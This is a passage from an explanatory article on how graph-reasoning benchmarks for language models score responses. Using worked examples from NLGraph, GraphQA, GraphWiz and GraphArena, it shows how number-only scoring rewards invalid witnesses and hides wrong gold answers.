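# Right numbers from wrong reasoning in graph benchmarks for language models

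## Graph problems, solutions and scores

A graph is a network of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of points, called edges. Road maps and friendship networks can both be represented as graphs, and computer scientists have exact algorithms for answering many questions about them. Since 2023, researchers have put such questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A graph benchmark is a collection of these problems. Each problem consists of a description of a network in words and a question about it, such as the length of the shortest route between two nodes. A scoring program compares the model's response with a stored solution.

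Suppose a problem asks for the size of the largest clique in a six-node graph, where a clique is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge. The model correctly answers four, but names C, D, E and F as the clique. C and F share no edge, so these nodes are not a clique. The only clique of four is A, B, C and D. A program that checks only the number still gives the response full marks. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduces the benchmark of the same name, shows a real error of this kind.

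### A six-node graph

The graph in the example has nodes A to F and ten edges: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, CE, DE, DF and EF. The edges have no direction, so AB and BA are the same edge. The graph has six triangles, which are cliques of three nodes: ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD, CDE and DEF. The largest clique is ABCD. A clique of five is impossible because each member would need at least four neighbours, and only C and D have that many.

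A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. A–C–E–F is a path of three edges. A–D–F has two edges, and no path from A to F is shorter because no edge joins them, so the distance from A to F is 2. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two of its nodes. Here D is a neighbour of every other node, so no two nodes are more than two edges apart, and the diameter is 2. A connected component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along paths but cannot reach any node outside the set. The example has one component, and adding two nodes G and H, joined only to each other, would create a second.

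Edges can also have numbers, called weights, that represent distances or costs. The length of a path is the sum of its weights, so the shortest path may use more edges than other paths. If AD and DF have weight 4 and every other edge has weight 1, A–D–F has length 8 and A–C–E–F has length 3. In flow problems, the number on an edge is its capacity, the most that can pass along it. A flow carries material from a source to a sink without exceeding any capacity, and the amount entering each node in between equals the amount leaving it. If every edge has capacity 1, the largest flow from A to F is 2, with one unit along A–D–F and another along A–C–E–F. No flow can be larger, because DF and EF are the only edges that reach F.

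### What a scorer can look at

A response to the clique question may contain a final number, the set of nodes behind it, and some account of how the model got there. The set of nodes is a witness, which is the structure whose length, size or value is the number, such as a path, node set or flow. The account is a trace, which is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes or an algorithm goes through. Each of these supports different conclusions, and a benchmark's score depends on which its designers chose to check.

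Number-only scoring marks a response right if its final number equals the gold answer, which is the answer stored with the problem. An exact algorithm has usually computed the gold answer, so a model that answers five for the example graph is wrong, whatever else it wrote. A match is much weaker evidence that the response is right. The largest clique in a six-node graph with at least one edge has between two and six members, so there are only five possible answers, and many kinds of faulty reasoning can lead to the correct one. Similarly, a response that gives A–C–F as the shortest path from A to F reports the correct length, 2, even though the graph has no edge CF.

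Checking a witness closes this gap, and for cliques it is cheap. A set of *k* nodes has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so a program needs six lookups to confirm ABCD and the same six to find the fault in CDEF. A witness is feasible if it exists in the graph and meets the basic rules of the problem. It is optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible witness beats it. ABC is feasible but not optimal, ABCD is both, and CDEF is neither. (GraphArena's categories for responses rest on this same pair of tests.)

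Feasibility and optimality require different evidence. The clique ABCD proves that the largest clique has *at least* four members, and the path A–D–F proves that the distance from A to F is *at most* 2. Neither structure alone rules out a larger clique or a shorter path. A scorer checks optimality by comparing the size of the witness with the gold answer. It should compute that size from the witness itself, since a model can state "four" and then list three nodes.

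The diameter is harder to check because it is a maximum over shortest paths. A–C–E–F is a real path of length 3, but this does not show that the diameter is 3, or even that any two nodes are three steps apart. Its length is relevant to the diameter only if no shorter path connects A and F, so the checker has to confirm that first. Tang and colleagues therefore define the task with "a shortest path" as the basic requirement and the greatest such length as the further one.

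Even an optimal witness doesn't show how the model found it. A program that always returned the first four nodes in the list would correctly answer ABCD here. If someone shuffled the letters on the same graph, that program would be right one time in fifteen on average, because the graph has fifteen sets of four nodes and only one is a clique. A model could also produce an optimal witness by recalling a published solution or making a lucky guess.

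Such differences might become visible in the trace. For example, a model might count triangles by listing ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD, DEF and CEF. The total of six is correct, but CEF is not a triangle and the model has missed CDE. The two errors cancel, so only someone who reads the list will notice them. Traces also have limits. A sound solution can take its steps in an order that the checker did not expect. The written steps are also part of the model's output, so a correct set of steps is good evidence that the text contains a valid derivation, but weaker evidence that the model relied on it to produce its answer.

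### Which questions have a witness

Whether a scorer has a structure to check depends first on the type of question. Graph benchmarks mostly use four types: yes/no, counting, search (find any structure that meets a condition) and optimisation (find the best one).

| Question about the example graph | Type | Answer | Natural witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one get from A to F? | Yes/no | Yes | A path, such as A–D–F |
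| How many triangles are there? | Counting | 6 | None short of the full list |
| Find a path that visits every node once | Search | Any such path | The answer itself, such as A–B–C–D–E–F |
| How long is the shortest path from A to F? | Optimisation | 2 | A–D–F |
| How large is the largest clique? | Optimisation | 4 | ABCD |
| How much can flow from A to F at capacity 1? | Optimisation | 2 | One unit each on A–D–F and A–C–E–F |

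In yes/no questions, "yes" and "no" often need different kinds of proof. A path proves that two nodes are connected. A proof that they are not could be, for instance, a set of nodes that contains only one of the two and has no edge leading out. If the example graph also had a separate pair of nodes, G and H, the set A to F would show that A cannot reach G. Similarly, a single cycle, or closed loop of edges, proves that a graph contains one, but proving that it contains none takes an argument about the whole graph. The difference is greater for a Hamilton path, which visits every node exactly once. One such path proves a "yes", but nobody knows a short form of proof that works for every "no".

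Counting questions differ in how well a list can support the answer. A node's degree is its number of edges, and a list of its neighbours supports the figure well enough. For example, D has degree 5 because its neighbours are A, B, C, E and F. For triangles, the scorer must check that every listed triangle is real and that none is missing, and by then it has more or less done the count itself. For some counts, the list would be too long to use. A graph of 20 nodes where every two share an edge has more than 10<sup>16</sup> different paths between any pair of nodes.

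Search questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is itself the witness, so there is no separate number to match. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) includes one that asks for a topological sort, an ordering of the nodes of a directed graph in which every edge points forwards. Several orderings may be valid, so comparing answers with one stored ordering would reject good ones. A program has to check whether the model's ordering is valid.

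Optimisation questions are the most exposed to right numbers from wrong reasoning, because they have both a natural witness, such as a path, and a number that summarises it, such as the path's length. A benchmark designer can write "Give the shortest path" and have a program check the answer edge by edge against the graph. "How long is the shortest path?" poses the same mathematical problem but may leave the scorer with only the number to check.

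### From network to text

A language model reads text, so someone must first write the graph out as text. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) compares nine ways of doing this, each combining a way of naming nodes with a way of describing edges. In one, the nodes are integers and the edges are pairs in brackets, so the example graph would begin (0, 1) (0, 2) (0, 3). Another lists all of a node's neighbours on one line: node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2 and 3. Others present the nodes as people, using first names or the names of *Game of Thrones* characters, and the edges as friendships or co-authored papers.

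The choice of format mattered a good deal for the models of the time. When Fatemi and colleagues asked PaLM 62B, a Google model, to list the neighbours of a node, it succeeded 19.8% of the time with bracketed pairs and 53.8% with one line per node, which puts the relevant names side by side. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 72.0% on shortest paths in graphs of 20 to 50 nodes when given a list of edges and 44.8% when given an adjacency matrix, a grid with one cell for every pair of nodes. A benchmark score therefore reflects reading as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model misread the graph or reasoned badly about it.

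One of the 2023 results is directly relevant to false witnesses. Fatemi and colleagues also asked models for the nodes that have *no* edge to a given node, and the best accuracy under any style of prompting was 0.5%. They attribute this to the text, which lists only the edges that exist. The flaw in CDEF is also a missing edge, between C and F, which a reader can find only by noticing that the pair never appears in the description. Current models may be much less prone to this weakness, but the text still makes a missing edge harder to spot than a present one.

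### Why researchers use these problems

The main attraction of graph problems is that a program can generate large numbers of them and compute the answers, so no human annotator has to write or mark anything. The simplest method, the Erdős–Rényi model, fixes the number of nodes and includes each possible edge with probability *p*. Wang and colleagues generated 29,370 problems from random graphs of this type and adjusted the difficulty by changing the number of nodes and *p*. Fatemi and colleagues generated 500 graphs from each of four random models and 100 of each of three regular shapes, such as stars. They used NetworkX, a programming library, to create the graphs and compute the answers.

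Generating new problems also helps against memorisation, a persistent worry with school-style tests whose questions may already be in a model's training data. Ten labelled nodes allow 45 possible edges and so 2<sup>45</sup> different graphs, about 35 trillion. A published set of test problems can still leak into training data, but the generator can replace it in minutes. Synthetic graphs are less realistic, so Tang and colleagues built their 10,000 problems from parts of real networks, including co-authorships and airline routes, and solved those exactly too.

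Some of the problems are formally hard. The yes/no versions of finding the largest clique, a Hamilton path or the shortest round trip through a set of cities are NP-complete. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would yield fast algorithms for all NP-complete problems, where "fast" means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the input size. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open question of P versus NP. In October 2026, a proof from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, as described in Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

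Benchmark designers get around the difficulty by keeping the graphs small. Tang and colleagues use at most 30 nodes for cliques, where even a naive search considers only about a billion sets of nodes, and at most 20 for round trips. They note that exact algorithms can still take hours on some tasks. That time is spent computing the gold answer, which a benchmark needs under any scoring method. Checking whether four named nodes form a clique adds only six lookups.

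## What the early benchmarks asked for and what their scorers checked

Every accuracy figure on a graph benchmark depends on five steps. A program generates a graph, computes the gold answer and writes the prompt. After the model responds, a scoring program extracts an answer from the text and compares it with the gold answer. Each step can let errors through, and some of these errors are not the model's.

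### From graph to score

*Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical problem, which is to find the total weight of the shortest path from node 8 to node 5 in a graph with ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, and twelve weighted edges. The shortest path is 8–6–5, whose edges have weights 1 and 3, so the gold answer is 4.

The generator determines how common each answer will be. For the 2023 benchmark NLGraph, Wang and colleagues discarded surplus connectivity questions until half of the node pairs were connected. For Hamilton paths, they kept only graphs that contain one. The answer to "is there such a path?" is therefore always yes, and a scorer that checked only for that word would give full marks to a model that answered yes without using the graph. The scorer has to check the path itself to tell good responses from bad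 ones.

If the designer calls the wrong library function to compute the gold answer, or writes a faulty function, the benchmark stores a wrong answer and every later comparison uses it.

Prompt templates can omit information that the gold answer depends on, such as the edge weights, so that the model cannot solve the problem. They can also ask for less than the task's definition requires. The problem above first tells the model to output the shortest path, but its last sentence asks only for the weight.

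Extraction usually discards the witness. Suppose a model answers the problem with the route 8–3–5 and adds 1 and 3. Nodes 3 and 5 share no edge, but the extraction program keeps only the total, 4, and discards the rest. The program can also fail a sound response if the answer is not in the expected place. Designers try to prevent that by fixing the wording, for instance by having every response end with "The answer is" and the result.

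Comparing a response with the gold answer is trivial when the answer is a word or a number. If the response is a structure, the scorer needs a small program that checks it against the graph, and someone has to write one for each task.

### GraphQA and GraphWiz

Tang and colleagues, who introduced GraphArena, argued that earlier benchmarks, including NLGraph and GraphQA, required only a yes, a no or a numerical value, and that models could exploit this format by guessing. That is true of some of these benchmarks, but not of much of NLGraph.

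Fatemi and colleagues built the GraphQA benchmark for their study of ways to write graphs as text. The main experiment used six tasks. Edge existence and cycle check are yes/no questions. Node count, edge count and node degree each require a number. The sixth task, connected nodes, requires a list of a given node's neighbours. The criticism does not apply to this task because the answer itself contains the evidence needed to check it.

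A node's degree is the length of its neighbour list, so GraphQA's results for the two tasks can be compared. With one line of text per node and worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 62B gave the right degree 75.0% of the time and the right list 30.2% of the time. Without examples, it did better on the list (53.8%) than on the degree (25.0%). The tasks evidently differ in more than the amount of structure they require, so we can't tell from these figures how many correct degrees rested on a faulty list. But the figures are a good reason not to use a score for the number in place of a score for the structure.

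Chen, Tang and Li (2024), in *GraphWiz*, relied more heavily on bare answers. They trained a language model, also called GraphWiz, to solve graph problems with written-out reasoning, and released a dataset, GraphInstruct, to train and test it. The test set has 400 problems for each of nine tasks, on graphs of up to 100 nodes. Five tasks are yes/no questions: whether two nodes are connected, and whether a graph contains a cycle, is bipartite (its nodes split into two groups with no edge inside either), has a Hamilton path, or contains a given smaller graph. Three have a number as the answer, which is the weight of a shortest path, the largest sum of node weights in any triangle, or the maximum flow. Only the ninth task, topological sort, requires a structure, in this case an ordering of the nodes.

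Some of these formats require less than the task definitions do. In the appendix to *GraphWiz*, the goal of the shortest-path task is to find a path, and the goal of the flow task is to plan how to route the flow. The loss is clearest in the Hamilton task. NLGraph requires the path, which a program can check edge by edge, whereas the GraphWiz question ends with a request for "Yes or No", and the stored answer is one of those words.

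An experiment in the same paper confirms how little these tasks require beyond the final answer. Chen and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which compute directly on the graph and here output only a label or a number, on seven of the nine tasks. They left out topological sort and Hamilton path, which they said need path-based reasoning. The networks detected cycles with 84.0% to 87.5% accuracy, against 52.5% for GPT-4 with two worked examples. Because the task was only to detect a cycle, a model could score well without producing a witness, such as the cycle itself.

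Chen and colleagues were aware of the problem. One of their baselines, a language model trained on bare answers, slightly outscored GPT-4 on average, and they wrote that it was unclear whether its results came from random guessing or from understanding the tasks. Three of the four people who wrote GraphArena had also worked on GraphWiz, so their later criticism also applies to their own earlier test set.

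### NLGraph

Only two of the eight tasks in NLGraph (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023), connectivity and cycle detection, are yes/no questions. For topological sort, Hamilton path and bipartite matching, an external program checks the model's solution. The prompts present bipartite matching as assigning applicants to jobs they want. No applicant or job may appear twice, and the assignment must be as large as possible. The README for the public code describes a separate evaluation program for each task. The release also includes the raw graphs, so other researchers can check a solution against the edges.

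The shortest-path task requires both the path and its total weight, and it has two scores. Exact match requires the path to be feasible and optimal. Partial credit gives any feasible path 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of shorter paths plus one. In the six-node example graph, AD and DF have weight 4 and all other edges have weight 1. The shortest path from A to F is A–C–E–F, which gets partial credit of 1. A–B–C–E–F has length 4 and gets 1/2 because only one path is shorter. A path through the missing edge CF gets no credit, whatever total the model reports.

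The published scores suggest that exact match was even stricter than this definition. When Wang and colleagues added only an instruction to think step by step, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 8.89% on exact match and 62.39% on partial credit for the easier graphs. The definition cannot produce both figures, because a path that is not the shortest has a rank of at least 2 and so earns at most half a point. If 8.89% of the paths were the shortest, partial credit would average only 54.4% even if every other path were second best. Exact match must have also required something else, most likely a correctly stated total weight. In one example in the paper's appendix, GPT-3.5 lists the right path, 3–2–0–1, but gives its weight as 3 instead of 5, so scoring only the number would have rejected a correct path.

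The criticism looks stronger if one counts problems instead of tasks. Connectivity and cycle detection account for 3,382 of the 5,902 problems in NLGraph's standard set, more than half. For these, the default scorer checks only whether the model's "true" or "false" is correct. An example in the appendix shows how a response with wrong reasoning can pass. It asks whether a graph with the edges 1–7, 0–6, 1–3, 4–5, 1–0, 0–4, 0–2 and 7–2 contains a cycle. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both answer yes, which matches the gold answer. GPT-4 names 1–7–2–0–1, which is a cycle. GPT-3.5 names 0–6–4–5–7–1–0, but the graph has no edge between 6 and 4 or between 5 and 7.

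GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake on another graph, where it was marked wrong. Asked whether nodes 4 and 5 were connected, it answered yes, based on a path that used a nonexistent edge between nodes 0 and 6. The correct answer was no. An invented edge lowers a yes/no score only when it leads the model to the wrong answer.

In NLGraph's last task, the model must carry out one layer of a graph neural network by hand. Each node has a pair of numbers, and its new pair is the sum of its neighbours' old pairs. The gold answer is the full table of new pairs. Exact match requires every pair to be correct, and partial credit is either the share of nodes with a correct pair or the average relative error. Checking the whole table is much stricter than checking a single number, but a wrong calculation can still produce a correct pair. In a six-node example, GPT-3.5 used some neighbours' new pairs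 instead of their old ones. For node 5 this gave [1,4] instead of [1,2]. For node 4 it added [1,2], [1,0] and [0,0] instead of [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1], but both sums are [2,2]. Exact match would reject the response because of node 5, while partial credit by node would be five out of six, counting node 4 as correct.

### Maximum flow in NLGraph

It is unclear what was scored in the remaining task, maximum flow. Wang and colleagues write that they ask the model for a plan that routes as much flow as possible, and that they score an exact match with the optimal plan. But in the appendix prompts they ask only for the value of the maximum flow from one node to another, and the stored answer is a sentence with a single value and no plan.

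Partial credit compares the value *t* of the model's solution with the value *s* of the optimal plan. The score is *t*/*s* if *t* is at most *s*, and 0 otherwise. In the example graph at capacity 1, the maximum flow from A to F is 2, so a response of 1 would earn half a point, 2 a full point and 3 nothing. If the scorer reads *t* from the response, the response can get these scores without giving a route, and a plan that sends a unit along the missing edge CF would still earn a full point as long as its total was 2.

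Two details suggest that *t* is a stated value. First, there is a rule for *t* greater than *s*, which would be unnecessary if a program computed *t* from a feasible plan, since no feasible flow can exceed the maximum. Second, the random baseline that Wang and colleagues compare the models with picks a random valid path for shortest paths, but for maximum flow it picks a random value between 0 and the sum of all capacities. This isn't conclusive, since a scorer could check a plan as well, but number-only scoring fits the prompts, the stored answers, the credit rule and the baseline.

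Wang and colleagues themselves doubted some of the flow scores. On the harder graphs, text-davinci-003 earned the most partial credit, 22.07%, when the prompt contained worked examples with their reasoning. The score fell to 8.62% when they sampled five such responses per problem and took the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. They concluded that the higher figure was "more like guessing". If the responses had included the flow along each edge, they could have checked which values matched a valid flow.

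Even the worked examples contain errors. In circulating copies of the flow data, one example sends a unit from node 2 to node 0 and then to node 4, along two edges that are not in its graph. The unit should have gone through node 6. The example still reaches the correct total of 13, so it shows the model a right number derived from wrong reasoning.

The three benchmarks compare as follows.

| Benchmark | Task | Requested | What the score depends on |
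|---|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | Connectivity, cycle detection | Yes or no | The word |
| NLGraph | Topological sort, Hamilton path | An order or a path | A program's check against the edges |
| NLGraph | Bipartite matching | An assignment | A program's check of validity and size |
| NLGraph | Shortest path | A path and its weight | Feasibility and optimality, with credit by rank |
| NLGraph | Maximum flow | A plan in the paper, a value in the prompts | Apparently the value |
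| NLGraph | Graph neural network | A pair of numbers per node | The full table, with partial credit |
| GraphQA | Edge existence, cycle check | Yes or no | The word |
| GraphQA | Node count, edge count, degree | A number | The number |
| GraphQA | Connected nodes | A list of neighbours | The list |
| GraphWiz | Cycle, connectivity, bipartite check, Hamilton path, subgraph matching | Yes or no | The word |
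| GraphWiz | Shortest path, triangle sum, maximum flow | A number | The number |
| GraphWiz | Topological sort | An order | The order |

### Wrong gold answers

All of this assumes that the gold answer is right, but Hu and colleagues checked several of the datasets and found tasks where it was wrong.

Their clearest case is the Hamilton task in GraphWiz. The function that computed the gold answers should try every way of extending a path and back up whenever it gets stuck. But when a branch fails, the function returns the text "No path found", and the code one level up checks only that it has received something, so it passes the message on as a result and the search ends. The function therefore tries only a single walk from the first node, always moving to the first unvisited neighbour. The stored answer is yes if that walk happens to cover the whole graph, and no otherwise.

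Hu and colleagues give a counterexample with nodes 0 to 4 and edges 0–1, 0–3, 0–4, 0–2, 1–3 and 3–4. The stored answer is "No", but 2–0–1–3–4 is a Hamilton path. Node 2's only neighbour is node 0, so a Hamilton path has to begin or end at node 2 and can't start from node 0, which is the only starting point the faulty function tries. Any path the function does find is real, so the "Yes" labels are correct, but an unknown share of the "No" labels are wrong.

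The complaint about subgraph matching is more debatable. According to Hu and colleagues, GraphWiz used a function that tests for a monomorphism, although the task's definition requires an isomorphism. The two tests differ in whether extra edges matter. Suppose the smaller graph is a chain X–Y–Z and the larger one is a triangle. A monomorphism test finds the chain in the triangle because it ignores the third edge. NetworkX's isomorphism test returns no because it requires the chosen nodes to have exactly the chain's edges. But Chen and colleagues define the task as deciding whether the larger graph has a subgraph isomorphic to the smaller one, and in common mathematical usage a subgraph may leave out edges between its nodes. On that reading, the original function was right, and the problem is that the definition allows two gold answers.

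Hu and colleagues corrected the Hamilton path and subgraph matching tasks before running their own tests. Chen and colleagues had reported that the version of GraphWiz built on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored 59.0% on Hamilton paths and 81.5% on subgraph matching. What appears to be the same model scored 69.5% and 40.5% on the corrected sets. On the other seven tasks, the two papers' figures for it differ by at most 3.3 points. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of the change, but the 41-point fall on subgraph matching suggests that the model had largely learned to agree with the original labels.

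Two further errors are in a different dataset also called GraphInstruct, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024. One of its tasks is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, but the prompts leave out the edge weights, which a model cannot infer. The other error is in a task on PageRank, a measure of importance in which each node repeatedly passes its score along its outgoing edges. Hu and colleagues show a five-node graph for which the stored answer is node 1 and the correct answer is node 2. The simplest version of the calculation confirms this, with node 2 leading after each of the three rounds and finishing with about 0.23, against 0.14 for node 1.

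Comparing only final answers hides errors in the gold answers, because a mismatch looks the same whether the model or the gold answer is wrong. When models often fail at a task, a mismatch gives no one a reason to check the gold answer. GPT-4 scored 75.75% on the original Hamilton set with two worked examples, but that score doesn't separate the model's mistakes from the dataset's. On the five-node counterexample, a model that carelessly answers "No" is marked correct, while one that finds the path and answers "Yes" is marked wrong.

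Asking for the witness would have exposed the fault almost at once, because the first model to return 2–0–1–3–4 would have given the scorer a path that exists in the graph and contradicts the gold answer. A witness can also expose a stored number that is below the optimum. If the stored clique size is three and a model returns a real clique of four, the dataset is wrong. Stored numbers above the optimum are harder to catch this way. If the stored size is five and the largest clique has four members, every response fails, just as it might on a hard problem.

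### One task, several scores

Scores for the same task are hard to compare across benchmarks because each group uses its own data and output format. Hu and colleagues raise this problem and give the example of shortest-path tasks, where some datasets require the path and others don't. Their results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, show how much the scores can differ.

| Task | NLGraph | GraphWiz | Luo and colleagues' GraphInstruct |
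|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 98.3% | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| Topological sort | 20.0% | 100.0% | 59.0% |
| Shortest path | 35.9% | 8.5% | 57.3% |

Graph size explains some of the spread in scores, since GraphWiz has the largest graphs, but not all of it. NLGraph and Luo and colleagues' dataset both have graphs with tens of nodes at most, yet their flow scores differ by more than 80 points. Topological-sort scores are higher on the larger graphs, with a perfect result on GraphWiz and 20.0% on NLGraph. Differences in what the scorers extracted and accepted are a likely cause, although the figures alone cannot confirm this. The 98.3% flow score should therefore not be taken as evidence that the model could route flows.

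By 2025 these benchmarks had also become easy for models that write code. Hu and colleagues had a language model design an algorithm and turn it into a program, which they ran on the graph. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, this raised the average score from 41.4% to 99.3% on NLGraph and from 61.3% to 99.9% on GraphQA. They responded with a harder benchmark, GraphAlgorithm, which has 239 problems from programming contests and 3,041 test instances.

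The new benchmark still compares final answers, at least in part. The sample problem in the paper describes a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles, and requires only a single integer, the size of the largest part that meets a certain condition, not the part itself. The risk is somewhat different when a program produces the number. Code that reads the edge list won't follow an edge that isn't there, as a model reasoning in prose can, but it can still apply a wrong rule that gives the right size on many of the test graphs.

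## How an invalid structure can give the right number

GraphArena's published example is a network of five authors from DBLP, an academic publication database. The authors are Claudiu, Daniel, Nicola, Fabien and Valentin, and an edge means two of them have collaborated at least five times. The prompt lists eight of the ten possible edges, and the task is to name the members of the largest clique. The missing edges are Claudiu–Fabien and Valentin–Fabien, so the answer is everyone except Fabien.

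Tang and colleagues print the responses of three models. DeepSeek-V2 named the right four authors. GPT-4o named Daniel, Nicola and Valentin, who form a clique, but it left out Claudiu, who has worked with all three. Llama3-8b, a small open model from Meta, named Claudiu, Daniel, Nicola and Fabien. Every pair in that set shares an edge except Claudiu and Fabien. GraphArena labels this response hallucinatory, its term for a well-formatted response whose witness is not feasible.

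A scorer that checks only the number would count the names and get four, three and four. It would pass Llama3-8b, whose set is invalid, and fail GPT-4o, whose clique is valid. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Tang and colleagues name the missing edge and write that such scoring would misclassify the error as a correct answer. They make the same point in the version for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, but don't name the edge.

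The graph has five sets of four authors, and only one is a clique. A model that dropped one author at random would find the clique one time in five but give the right number every time, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### Right size, wrong members

In the six-node example from earlier, the false clique CDEF consists of two triangles, CDE and DEF, which share the edge DE. Only the edge CF is missing. Llama3-8b's set has the same shape: Claudiu, Daniel and Nicola form one triangle, and Daniel, Nicola and Fabien form another. A model could produce such a set by checking a new node against some of the existing members but not all. The published response is only a list of names, so we can't tell whether Llama3-8b did this.

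Apart from the true clique, ABCD, the graph has fourteen sets of four nodes. Three of them (ACDE, BCDE and CDEF) lack one edge, and the other eleven lack at least two. All fourteen have the right size, because a missing edge cannot change the number of nodes in a set. A faulty set would fail number-only scoring only if it also had the wrong number of nodes, as ABCDE does.

The same is true of other tasks where the answer is the size of a set. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. The smallest cover of the example graph has four nodes, such as B, C, D and F. A model that gave A, B, C and D would have the right size but the wrong set, because that set includes neither end of the edge EF.

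### An invented edge with a matching total

When the answer is a sum of weights, an invented edge usually changes the number. One of the sample problems that Chen and colleagues print in *GraphWiz* asks for the weight of the shortest path from node 0 to node 8. The graph has these twelve edges:

| Edge | Weight | Edge | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4 | 2–7 | 5 |
| 1–2 | 7 | 3–6 | 1 |
| 1–7 | 1 | 4–8 | 3 |
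| 1–3 | 4 | 5–6 | 6 |
| 2–6 | 2 | 6–8 | 8 |
| 2–4 | 8 | 7–8 | 7 |

The shortest path is 0–1–7–8, with a weight of 4 + 1 + 7 = 12. GPT-4 answered 14, which any scorer would reject.

As a constructed example, suppose a model gives the path 0–1–3–8. The first two edges are real and have weight 4 each. Nodes 3 and 8 share no edge, but the model invents one with weight 4, so the total is again 12. If the invented weight were 3 or 5, the total would be 11 or 13, and a number-only scorer would reject it. Other invented edges could also give 12, such as 1–8 with weight 8 or 2–8 with weight 1, but most would not. Comparing totals therefore gives some protection against invented edges here, whereas comparing clique sizes gives none once the model has settled on four nodes.

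### Errors that cancel

Counting problems allow a different kind of coincidence, in which errors cancel. In a constructed response, a model lists the example graph's six triangles as ABC, ACD, BCD, CDE, DEF and CEF. It misses ABD and includes CEF, which is not a triangle. The reported count is the true count minus the missed triangles plus the false ones, which here is 6 − 1 + 1 = 6.

If the model had consistently treated CF as an edge, it would have added both CDF and CEF and reported eight triangles, which is wrong. It gets full marks only because it used the invented edge once and also missed a real triangle.

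Checking the edges of each listed triangle would show that CEF is not a triangle, but not that ABD is missing. A checker also has to look for repeats, since a model could list ABC twice and leave out ABD. Every item would then be a real triangle, and the total would still be six.

Language models make both kinds of error. *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (2024), which introduces the MAGMA benchmark, separately counts the expected nodes or edges that a model left out and the false ones it added. Weaker models were more likely to leave items out than to add false ones. If they made the same errors in a counting problem, their totals would tend to be too low, and the errors would cancel out less often than if omissions and additions were equally common.

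Errors can also cancel inside a calculation. In the graph neural network example from NLGraph described earlier, GPT-3.5 added the wrong three pairs of numbers for node 4 and still got the correct sum, [2,2].

### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

Some errors leave the answer correct without a second error to cancel them, because the answer would be the same even if the mistaken claim were true. The clearest case is a yes/no question, such as whether two nodes are connected. Adding an edge to a graph never disconnects two nodes, so if a path between them already exists, "yes" is still correct however many edges the model invents.

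Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *GUNDAM*, asked four models whether two nodes were connected in each of two graphs. In the first graph, a path existed and all four models answered yes. Three gave valid paths, but Vicuna-7B, a small open model, used a nonexistent edge from node 17 to node 16. In the second graph, no path existed, but GPT-3.5 invented an edge between nodes 6 and 4, Vicuna-7B invented one between 6 and 5, and both answered yes. If only the answers were scored, Vicuna-7B would lose a mark for the second invented edge but not the first. Ouyang and colleagues also examined other errors by GPT-3.5 and found that it tended to invent edges to join unconnected nodes. A test set with many connected pairs would hide much of that tendency.

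A task that requires the path itself can expose errors that a question about whether a path exists would miss. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examines the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on very long path-finding problems. Among 20 responses with an incorrect path, 16 contained an invented edge, 13 missed one of the edges leaving the start node, and 11 did both. These responses were wrong because the task required a valid path. But the model had overlooked a branch that led to the target, so "yes" would have been correct if the question had only asked whether a path existed.

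#### A false match in GraphWiz

Chen and colleagues found a more complicated case, which they call a "false positive response", in the output of their own model, GraphWiz. The task was to decide whether a directed graph with nodes 0 to 8 contains a pattern with five nodes, a to e, and four edges: a→e, a→d, b→c and c→e. GraphWiz correctly answered yes.

The written reasoning does not support that answer. GraphWiz first lists three outgoing edges from node 3, to nodes 4, 5 and 6. A few sentences later it adds a fourth edge, to node 7, which does not exist. It then matches 3→5→7 with a→e→d and 3→7→8 with a→d→e, although the pattern has no edge between d and e in either direction. It never assigns nodes to b and c.

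A valid match does exist, with nodes 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8 standing for a, b, c, e and d respectively, because the graph contains 0→5, 0→8, 2→3 and 3→5. These five nodes have no other edges between them, so the answer is yes under both of Hu and colleagues' definitions, the one that allows extra edges and the one that doesn't. The question required only a one-word answer, so the model's invented match didn't affect its score.

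The same fault appears in the worked examples that Chen and colleagues put in their prompts for GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In one example, the task is to decide whether a six-node graph has a Hamilton path. The solution is yes, with the path 0–1–4–5–3–2, but nodes 3 and 2 share no edge. The answer is still correct, because moving node 2 to the front gives a valid Hamilton path, 2–0–1–4–5–3.

The term "false positive" was already used for such responses in work on school-style mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) defines a false positive as a response with the correct final answer but incomplete or incorrect reasoning, and estimates that about 8% of one model's correct answers on a mathematics benchmark were false positives.

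#### Invented edges in graph colouring

In graph colouring, an invented edge has the opposite effect. The task is to give each node one of a fixed number of colours so that nodes that share an edge have different colours. An extra edge adds a restriction, so it can make a colourable graph uncolourable but never the reverse.

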